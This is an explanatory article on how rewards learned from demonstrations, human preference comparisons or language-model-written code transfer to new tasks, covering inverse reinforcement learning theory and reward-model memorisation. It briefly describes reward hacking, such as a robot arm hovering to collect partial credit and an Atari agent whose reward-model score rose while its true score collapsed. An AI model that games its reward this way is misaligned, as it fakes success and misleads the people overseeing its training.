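# How far rewards learned from demonstrations, human preferences or language-model code carry to new tasks

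## Where rewards come from and what it means for one to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and in the later stages of training large language models. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. For most other tasks, somebody has to construct it, usually in one of three ways: people demonstrate the task, people compare attempts at it, or a language model writes the reward as computer code. Each method relies on human work done with a particular task in mind. Researchers disagree about how far the resulting rewards transfer to other tasks. Transfer matters because collecting new supervision for every task is slow and expensive.

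### Policy, reward and return

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. At each moment the arm is in some state (the angles of its joints, the position of the cup) and takes some action, such as closing the gripper a little. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action. A reward function assigns a number to a situation, action or output, and training adjusts the policy to make that number large. The simplest reward function for this task gives 1 at the step when the cup comes to stand on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every earlier step.

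The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an arm that succeeds at step 50 gets a return of about 0.61, compared with about 0.37 if it succeeds at step 100. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so it favors faster success even though the reward has no term for speed.

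*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the environment fixes the states, actions and physics of such a problem, but the task designer has to supply the reward. Writing a good one by hand is hard. If the reward comes only at the end, an untrained policy has nothing to learn from, so engineers add partial credit for steps such as bringing the gripper near the cup. The arm may then learn to hover beside the cup and collect partial credit until time runs out. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward without doing the job.

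Language models fit the same scheme. As Liu explains in the course notes *Reward Learning*, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward often arrives only once, for the complete answer.

### What a person has to supply

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. A person steers the robot arm through the task, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which those movements are good choices. The person must be able to do the task, or at least to make the robot do it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that this rules out some behaviour, such as that of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Even with a skilled demonstrator, the reward remains ambiguous, because many different rewards explain the same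 behaviour. If the demonstrator always sets the cup at the left end of the shelf, the recordings fit "cup on the shelf" and "cup at the left end" equally well.

Comparisons require less of people than demonstrations do, because a judge only has to recognise the better attempt, not perform the task. The two attempts and the judge's label together form a preference pair. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so the whole job took between 30 minutes and five hours. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

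The comparisons then train a reward model, a neural network that acts as a reward function. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward of attempt A, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the network scores one cup attempt at 3 and another at 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the formula predicts that a judge will choose the first attempt 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). For a difference of 1, this penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose the higher-scoring attempt and 1.31 if the judge chose the other.

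The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. This matters for transfer because people usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and those comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main weakness of models that score each answer separately, because they need a stable scale across prompts, domains and levels of difficulty.

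A language model can write reward code, a short program, from a description of the task. For the cup, the program might subtract the distance between cup and shelf and add a bonus once the cup stands still. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes several such systems, including Eureka, which improves its code using training statistics, and Text2Reward, which still uses human feedback to revise its code.

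People still have to provide some inputs, which Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) list in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Many of these systems read the source code of the simulated environment. Eureka also needs a fitness function, which measures true task success. It trains a policy on each candidate reward function and keeps the candidate whose policy scores best on that measure. Somebody has to write the fitness function before the search can start, and for some tasks this is itself a hard problem. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, adds that an expert must first describe the environment as a set of named objects and properties, because code can only refer to things that have names, and a real kitchen has no variable for the height of a cup.

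Cardenoso and Caarls tried to do without the fitness function and the source code by having language models devise the success measure from a written description of the system and the goal. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better. But the average candidate reward failed, so they had to run the procedure several times and keep the best reward.

### The argument against transfer

Demonstrations, labels, success measures and environment details are all task-specific supervision when someone must supply them for one particular task or domain. The case against relying on the resulting rewards elsewhere goes like this:

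1. Supervision fixes the reward only on the situations it covers.
2. A new task changes those situations, or changes what counts as good in them.
3. So somebody must supervise the reward again, or it will err.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, write that most inverse reinforcement learning needs new expert demonstrations whenever the task changes, and that earlier preference-based work trained reward models for single domains. They add that most methods in which a language model designs the reward assume privileged state information, meaning facts such as exact object positions that a simulator can report but a real robot often cannot get. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, similarly criticize older methods for needing expert data, and reward-code methods for needing human feedback or long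 searches. Both groups are introducing their own systems, which gives them some reason to present earlier work as narrow.

Surveys report much the same about language models, and their writers have less at stake. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, finds that most reward models serve narrow domains and often generalise weakly across tasks. Liu and colleagues write that each new setting requires either training a new reward model or accepting a poor one. Even when a program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution without human effort, every new problem needs its own known solution, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

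The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third could fail, because a score that the labels don't fix may still be right. A reward model shown a plate instead of a cup still returns a number, which depends partly on the model's architecture and earlier training. That number might track success, or it might track a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make an output good. If all the successful cup attempts, and only those, ended with an open gripper, a network could fit the labels perfectly by rewarding open grippers, and it would then reward an arm for dropping the plate.

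### The reply from broad data and prior knowledge

Defenders of transfer can accept all of that and still argue that a reward model doesn't have to learn everything from its labels. Most current reward models start from a pre-trained backbone, a general language or vision-language model that has already learned a lot about cups, plates, shelves and finished jobs. The labels then only have to identify a concept the backbone already has, and that concept also applies to cases that weren't labeled. Training data that span many tasks, robots and camera angles also help, because few shortcuts hold across all of them and a new task is less likely to be far from everything seen before.

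Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave an early version of this idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They suggested that agents effective at broad real-world tasks may have had to learn concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and that conveying a reward in terms of those concepts could take far less effort than teaching it from scratch. They also raised the opposite possibility, that learners without human inductive biases (the tendencies that determine how a learner extrapolates) may solve tasks in surprising and unwanted ways.

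Liang and colleagues built their robot reward model from a pre-trained backbone and over a million trajectories, each the record of one attempt. Liu and colleagues compared how well ten language models solved mathematics and coding problems with how well they spotted wrong answers to such problems. Models that were better at one were mostly better at the other, as one would expect if judging draws on general competence. GPT-4o was an exception, since it solved few of the problems but judged answers well.

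Prior knowledge seems less reliable without reward training. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested whether the reward for the same robot trajectory stays the same when someone rewords the instruction. For many general-purpose vision-language models, it changed substantially. Two dedicated reward models were more stable, and greater size alone did not fix the problem. So the reply is worth taking seriously only when it combines prior knowledge with reward training. The claim is then that the supervision, though large at a million trajectories, does not have to be collected again for each task.

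### Three things that can transfer

Transfer means reusing a reward, without new supervision, on tasks, domains or environment dynamics it was not made for. The word covers three rather different achievements.

A finished reward function may transfer, as when the cup program runs unchanged on an arm with weaker motors. A trained reward model may also transfer. For example, given the instruction "put the plate in the rack" and a video of the attempt, the network scores the attempt sensibly though its training data contained no plates. Or a method may transfer, meaning that someone runs the same procedure again to produce a new reward for the plate instead of reusing the cup reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* uses this last sense when it describes the efficient generation of reward functions, without human supervision, as particularly important for transfer. The method deserves less credit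 if a person has to write a new fitness function for the plate, because that is still human supervision in another form.

Disputes about transfer can easily confuse a reward function with the method that produced it. A method may succeed on dozens of tasks without ever reusing a reward, and if one of its reward functions fails on a new task, that is no evidence against the method.

### Kinds of change

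Data are in-distribution when they come from the same kind of source as the training set, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The term "out-of-distribution" covers changes that do quite different kinds of damage.

The environment's dynamics, meaning how actions lead to new states, may change. If a robot's motors become weaker, its policy has to relearn the movements, but "cup on the shelf" still describes success, so a reward that depends only on the result can still work. A reward inferred from demonstrations may fail, because the recorded movements reflect the old motors as well as the goal. Leike and colleagues considered changed conditions a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair the policy if the reward model still works.

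New prompts and scenes can differ slightly or greatly from those used in training. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a robot reward model on reworded instructions, then on closing a drawer when training had shown only opening it, then on real camera images instead of simulated ones. For language models, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes prompt shift, such as when a model trained to summarise one collection of texts is given news articles instead.

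The prompts can also stay the same while the answers change, for instance because a different language model writes them. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured the effects of changed prompts and changed answers separately. According to Liu and colleagues, the reward model picked the better answer 72.3% of the time on familiar data, 70.3% after the prompts were translated into other languages, and 65.7% after random words replaced some of the words in the answers. Guessing would score 50%, so altering the answers removed about three tenths of the model's advantage over guessing.

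Sometimes only the criterion for a good response changes between tasks. One case in *RMGAP* (2026) has several definitions of "armed robbery". A terse, formal one suits a request for the precise legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ranks the definitions the same way for every request must get one of these two wrong, even if it represents both texts accurately.

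The last kind of change can occur without a new task. Training a policy against a reward moves its behaviour towards whatever scores highest, and Liu warns that the reward may be least reliable there. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which a new agent was trained against a frozen reward model. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its true game score collapsed.

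Reward transfer matters for the oversight of advanced AI because one leading hope is to train systems on tasks that people can judge well and then rely on them for tasks that people judge badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, examines this plan for AI systems that do safety research. The paper's objection is that nobody can directly measure whether the training has carried over to a task if nobody can reliably check the results.

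## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with transfer in mind. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

For the robot arm whose motors have become weaker, that holds only if the inferred reward concerns the cup. It might instead concern the movements that used to bring the cup to the shelf, and demonstrations alone are often not enough to distinguish the two. Ng and Russell already identified this as the central difficulty, since many rewards fit any observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits all behaviour because it makes every policy equally good.

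### Potential-based shaping

Some of the ambiguity has an exact form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the following change to a reward never alters which policy is best:

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s' the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. Entering a state adds γ times its potential to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts its potential. Discounting multiplies the later term by γ, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, which the agent can't influence.

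Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that adding potentials and rescaling are the only changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policy in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extended the result to cases where certain things about the dynamics are already known. Engineers add potentials to speed up learning, and language models that write reward code can do the same. But potentials make it harder to infer a reward, because the demonstrations look the same with or without them.

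In a small example, an agent starts in state A, where "left" leads to X and "right" leads to Y. Leaving X earns a reward of 1, leaving Y earns 0, and either exit ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose an algorithm infers a shaped reward with potential Φ(X) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, and stores it as a function of state and action.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
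| Left from A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Right from A | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving X | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Leaving Y | 0 | 0 |

In the original world, going left is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the learned reward, and going right is worth 0. The true reward gives the same values, so no demonstration in this world could expose the error.

Suppose the two actions then swap destinations, so that left leads to Y and right leads to X. Under the true reward, going right is now best and is worth 0.9. The learned reward still gives 9 for going left and values going right at 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1, so an agent that trains on it will go left. Before the swap, the 9 was a reward for reaching X, and a negative reward on leaving X offset it. Now the agent gets the 9 for going to Y, where no negative reward follows.

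A reward that depended only on the state would still have worked after the swap. For left to be the better choice in the original world, such a reward must be higher in X than in Y, so after the swap it favours going right.

An imperfect demonstrator reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, but not enough to identify it. Most of the theory assumes such an expert, who usually picks the better action but keeps some randomness. Under the standard model, with the randomness parameter set to 1, the expert in the original world goes left with probability σ(0.9), or about 71%. An observer can calculate the advantage of 0.9 from that frequency. This rules out the all-zero reward but not the shaped reward, which also gives an advantage of 0.9.

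### Restricting the reward to states

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built an algorithm around the observation about states. They call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. The shaped reward above is not disentangled with respect to a set that contains both the original and the swapped world.

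Their algorithm, known as AIRL, trains two things against each other. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the current policy, and the policy learns to produce steps that the classifier takes for the expert's. Inside the classifier is a score with a fixed structure:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The network h has the form of a potential, so it can absorb the shaping, which should leave g with the reward. After training, one discards h, keeps g as the reward model, and trains a new policy on it in the new environment. Fu and colleagues showed that without this structure, the classifier's score converges to a shaped reward whose potential is the long-run value of each state. This is the kind of reward that failed in the worked example.

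"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a test on a simulated four-legged "ant". The method inferred a reward from an ant running normally, and the ant's two front legs were then shrunk and disabled. A policy trained on a state-only reward, which depends on the ant's state but not its actions, learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3 on average. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, while the policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. In a second test, a maze's open passage moved to the other side after the reward was learned, and only the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

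The reward carried over where the policy failed, though it recovered only about two fifths of the attainable score. Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance when the dynamics didn't change. On a running task with the original dynamics, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 for the unrestricted version. A reward that depends only on states cannot penalize effort, for example.

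The theory behind AIRL has needed correction. Fu and colleagues offered a proof that a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the training environment meets a "decomposability" condition. This condition requires chains of links to connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave a counterexample with three states, two of which the agent can never leave. It proposed a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In effect, the condition allows only one group of states in which the agent can end up permanently.

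Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) then argued in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that large environments almost always meet this condition. They modelled the unknown transition probabilities as random draws and applied random matrix theory. If they are right, the poor transfer that other researchers reported with AIRL comes from the training algorithm. They propose inferring the reward with one standard algorithm (PPO) and training the new policy with another (SAC).

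The practical advice may well be sound, but both the new condition and the old one are too weak. A world with two states shows this; *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses the same world for a related purpose. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the agent does. Because actions make no difference, the expert acts at random, and would also do so if the reward in state 1 were −1. Both conditions hold in this world and both rewards are state-only, yet the expert's demonstrations can't distinguish one reward from its opposite.

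The environment must have actions whose effects differ in enough ways. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) cites a condition of this kind that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had proved a year earlier. It requires rank |S| − 1 for the matrix made by subtracting each action's table of transition probabilities from that of a reference action and stacking the differences. In the two-state world the differences are all zero, so the condition correctly fails.

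### Two experts in different worlds

If the true reward depends on actions as well as states, one expert in one environment is never enough to pin it down. Rolland and colleagues studied what a second expert adds, one who pursues the same reward under different dynamics. For the slightly random expert, the reward and the policy π satisfy

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) v(s')

where T(s'|s, a) is the probability of reaching s' from s by action a, the sum runs over all next states, and λ sets the amount of randomness. The function v gives the long-run value of each state. It can be anything, and for every choice of v there is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. That leaves |S| unknown numbers.

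The second expert obeys an equation of the same form, with a different policy, dynamics and unknown v. Since both experts have the same reward, setting the two right-hand sides equal gives a system of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The matrix of this system has one row of blocks, [I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ], for each action a. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward does not change either expert's behaviour. The two experts therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

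In the worked example, an expert in the swapped world would go right about 71% of the time. The shaped reward predicts that the expert would almost always go left, because it scores left 17.1 higher than right. A few demonstrations in the swapped world would reveal this error.

Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and it held in all of them. But it cannot hold when the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather or a stock market. An expert who enjoys sunshine and an expert who is indifferent to it behave alike if neither can affect the weather, so no number of experts will reveal the difference.

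A reward often doesn't have to be fully identified to transfer. A reward inferred from two environments will work in a third if an expert in the third would have added no further information, which Rolland and colleagues expressed as another rank condition. They tested it on a grid where random wind pushes the agent around. Demonstrations from four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for other patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Demonstrations from experts who had seen mild fluctuations (0.02 and 0.04 on the model's scale) were still enough to predict behaviour under much larger ones (0.6).

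All of this assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the rank condition can hold without ensuring that the learned reward transfers to a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a second environment to their two-state world, where one action in one state has a tiny effect on what happens next. Any such effect, however small, satisfies the rank condition. Yet the reward with its sign flipped still explains both experts almost perfectly, and a policy trained on that flipped reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

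They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping terms that a given environment hides form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and a second environment hides a different subspace. The two always share one direction, the constant rewards. The next-smallest angle between them, θ₂, measures how different the environments are for this purpose. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on that reward loses at most

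ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

compared with the best policy, where η and σ are constants of the problem. So a wider angle permits sloppier estimates. In windy grids with up to a million demonstrations per expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that transfer did improve as the angle grew.

The guarantee covers every possible change of dynamics, but its constants can be very large. For the standard expert model, one factor in the bound is exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward and τ is the expert's randomness. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound describes the worst case and that typical cases may be much better. The bound is therefore of little use for estimating how many demonstrations a real project needs.

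### One expert and a small change

Often there is only one environment to learn from, and the new one differs slightly, for example because a motor is worn. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a guarantee for this case. It depends on the largest angle between the two environments' subspaces, which is small when the dynamics are similar. The permitted loss grows with the square of the sine of that angle, and unlike in the two-expert case, better data can't remove that loss.

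Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones, even in one state, some rewards that fit the expert perfectly are as wrong as possible in the new environment, with a distance of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far apart two rewards are. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, except in environments where actions never matter.

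The worked example can reproduce this if Φ(X) is −1,000 instead of 10. The learned reward for going left is then −900 and leaving X gives a reward of 1,001, so going left is still worth 0.9 in the original world. If left leads to Y by mistake 1% of the time in the new world, going left is worth 0.891 under the true reward and is still clearly best. Under the learned reward, its value is −900 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 1,001, or about −8.1, so the agent goes right. The 1% error reverses the choice because the learned reward consists of two very large rewards of opposite sign that nearly cancelled in the original world.

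This also explains how both results can be true. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how far apart the candidate rewards can be, and that limit appears squared in their bound, whereas Skalse and Abate set no limit. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which leaves more of it undetermined by the expert's behavior. In the original world, "right" never leads to X, so the reward for going right *and arriving in X* could be any number without affecting the expert, but that step does occur in the swapped world.

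The milder theorem seems more relevant in practice, since learning algorithms rarely infer rewards of a thousand to explain an advantage of 0.9. But the user then relies on the algorithm's tendency to infer modest rewards for protection, and the demonstrations contribute nothing to that tendency.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing environments from a fixed list of available dynamics.

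In a warm-up phase, the learner first requests demonstrations under each dynamics in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates, for each dynamics, how strongly the expert's behaviour would depend on the aspects of the reward that are still uncertain. It requests the next demonstration under the dynamics with the greatest information gain, updates its estimate and repeats the calculation.

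Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. Their bound for a learner that keeps cycling through the list grows with the list's length, because that learner continues to query dynamics that provide no new information. For dynamics outside the list, a further error remains if they depend on aspects of the reward that can't be learned from any listed dynamics. More demonstrations can't remove that error, so someone still has to assemble a varied list.

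In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave learners 100 demonstrations and a list of ten dynamics to choose from, in random problems with 20 states and five actions. In the "evenly diverse" lists, every pair of dynamics differed substantially, while the "unevenly diverse" lists mixed similar dynamics with isolated ones. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics.

| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
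|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

*Worst loss over unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100; lower is better.*

The variety of environments mattered most in the evenly diverse lists, where simply cycling through the environments cut the loss to about a sixth of what a single environment gave. Clever selection helped mainly when the list was uneven. The bottom two rows bear on Ng and Russell's hope that rewards would transfer better than copied behaviour. With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, even though the learner could retrain on that reward in each new environment. In these tests,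 rewards transferred better only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

In another test by Villin and colleagues, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result cycling achieved with 100. Active choice often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders aimlessly, which shows that no reachable square carries a special reward. The version without a warm-up did best in both experiments, but the proofs cover only the version with a warm-up.

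### Assumptions about experts, environments and goals

The guarantees for one and two experts assume a mathematical model of the demonstrator. In the most common model, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the approach built on this model as the most popular version of inverse reinforcement learning. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't behave as this model assumes. They extend their results to a broader family of randomness bonuses, but leave open whether any of these fits human behaviour better.

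How much this matters depends on the kind of mismatch. Skalse and Abate show that, for the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, the standard model must have the right dynamics and discount factor, though it can be wrong about how random the expert is. People are thought to discount the future in a different pattern from the one these models assume, and to care about risk, which the models ignore. The results of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and of Villin and colleagues are more encouraging. In both, imperfect experts only add an error term to the bounds, though the bounds also limit the size of the rewards. The experiments can't settle the matter, because in those of Fu and colleagues and of Villin and colleagues the "expert" was a program that optimised a known reward, so it was certain to fit the assumed model, or nearly so.

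The multi-expert theorems also require a finite list of states and a table of transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues allow the table to be estimated, but they add a safety margin because a small error in an estimate can change the rank of a matrix. Villin and colleagues further assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A robot arm controlled from camera images meets none of these conditions. AIRL handles continuous movement and unknown dynamics, but the evidence that it works there comes from its experiments, not its theorems.

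Every result in this line of work also keeps the goal fixed. The motors, wind or walls change, but the task is still to put the cup on the shelf. A reward inferred from cup demonstrations, even one identified perfectly up to a constant, doesn't determine whether a plate belongs in the rack. Robot reward models trained on large and varied collections of demonstrations attempt to transfer to new goals, but without the kind of guarantees these results provide.

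## Reward models trained on human preferences

A reward inferred from demonstrations applies to the goal the demonstrator was pursuing. Comparisons are more flexible because a judge can compare two answers to almost any request, so one reward model could in principle grade everything a language model writes. Developers rely on this when they collect comparisons for a limited set of prompts and then use the reward model on new ones.

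### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and video games. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that follows written instructions, and it became the standard way to fit language models to human preferences. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that InstructGPT handled Spanish and programming instructions remarkably well, although its fine-tuning data contained few of either. This result was encouraging for transfer, but it comes from the finished language model and doesn't show how well the reward model alone transfers.

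For text, one or more language models write at least two responses to each prompt, and a person or another language model compares them. The developer adds a final layer to a pre-trained model to turn the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. Training reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the preferred response scores well above the other.

This penalty does not depend on why the judge preferred the winner. At the start of training, the new layer gives all responses roughly the same score. The first updates therefore raise the score for any feature that winners have more of than losers on average, whether that is accuracy, politeness or the number of bullet points. Later updates can correct this only if the data contain pairs in which the better answer does not have more of the feature.

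Length is a good example because it is easy to measure. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the preferred response is the longer one in six public datasets. In Anthropic Helpful, a collection of human judgements about a chatbot's answers, the figure is 59%. A reward model that uses only length, giving b points to the longer response and 0 to the shorter, has the smallest average penalty when σ(b) = 0.59, so b = ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36. That penalty is 0.677, compared with 0.693 for a model that scores everything equally. Training will therefore teach the model to reward length, even though the improvement is small.

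In RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, the preferred answer is longer in only 34% of pairs, and the same procedure gives b ≈ −0.66, a preference for shorter answers. The length-only model from Anthropic Helpful would therefore choose correctly in about 34% of RAIL pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It would be right about 56% of the time on two other helpfulness datasets, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, because longer answers tend to win there too. A reward model that relies on a shortcut such as length can therefore appear to transfer modestly well to a new dataset.

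Real networks receive far more information than length, and with enough counterexamples they can learn when a short answer is better. But a large network can also reduce the penalty on a counterexample by memorising it.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this for each preference pair separately. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares reward models that trained on a pair with reward models that didn't:

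CM = E[P(winner preferred) | pair in the training data] − E[P(winner preferred) | pair held out]

P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigns to the judge's choice, and E is the average over models. Suppose the models give the judge's choice an average probability of 0.9 when they have trained on a pair and 0.4 when they haven't. Then CM is 0.5, and the models get the pair right only because they have trained on it. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 has a CM of 0.05 and hardly needs memorising. A pair with 0.3 in both cases has a CM of zero even though the models get it wrong, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

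Each dataset had 25 reward models, each trained on a different subset, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. All of a user's pairs were kept together, so a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them to a held-out one.

In both datasets, PRISM and Community, people chat with language models and choose between their responses. PRISM contains about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answer the user's opening message, the user rates each answer from 1 to 100, and the highest-rated model writes all later responses. The part of Community that Verhoeven and colleagues used has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, with all responses written by a single model. They described each response by 84 features, such as length, emotion and refusal, and added details about users and models to find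 out what made a pair easy to learn or to predict. A small network then predicted the memorisation scores from these features, explaining 39% of the variation in CM for PRISM and 33% for Community.

**Easy pairs.** Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorised the obvious cases instead of learning general rules from them. The more strongly users preferred the winner of a pair, the better the models did on that pair if they had trained on it, but the strength of preference made little difference on held-out pairs. Their explanation is that a model can reduce its total penalty by widening the score gap on pairs it already gets right.

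The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The training loss for PRISM included a term for the user's strength of preference. Earlier work had found that such a term helps on clearly different responses and hurts on similar ones, so the term may have produced part of the result. The Community models had no such term, and strength of preference was still the best predictor of memorisation. But Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate strength of preference for those models from cases where several users saw the same prompt. When those users disagree, the same two responses carry opposite labels, and no model that ignores the user's identity can fit both. Weak preferences would then be associated with poor training results even if the model allocated its capacity sensibly.

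In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote each response. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but each language model has a recognisable style, and the reward models ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as users did. When a usually unpopular language model had written the winning response, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on held-out pairs. They seem to have learned which styles usually win and memorised the exceptions. Judging by style works well within PRISM but is unreliable for a new language model, whose style may resemble that of a weak one.

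Community has only one response writer, so this shortcut isn't available. The models there did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as the others and raised similar topics, but most had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a trait of this group from its prompts and choices, though it is unclear what that trait is.

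On held-out pairs, the models favoured longer, more complex responses and responses that complied with the request. When the user had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models usually had to have trained on that pair to get it right. Among the PRISM pairs, the group that required the most memorisation included preferred responses as short as one word. The models thus default to favouring length, complexity and compliance on unfamiliar pairs, which matters for transfer because every pair in a new domain is unfamiliar.

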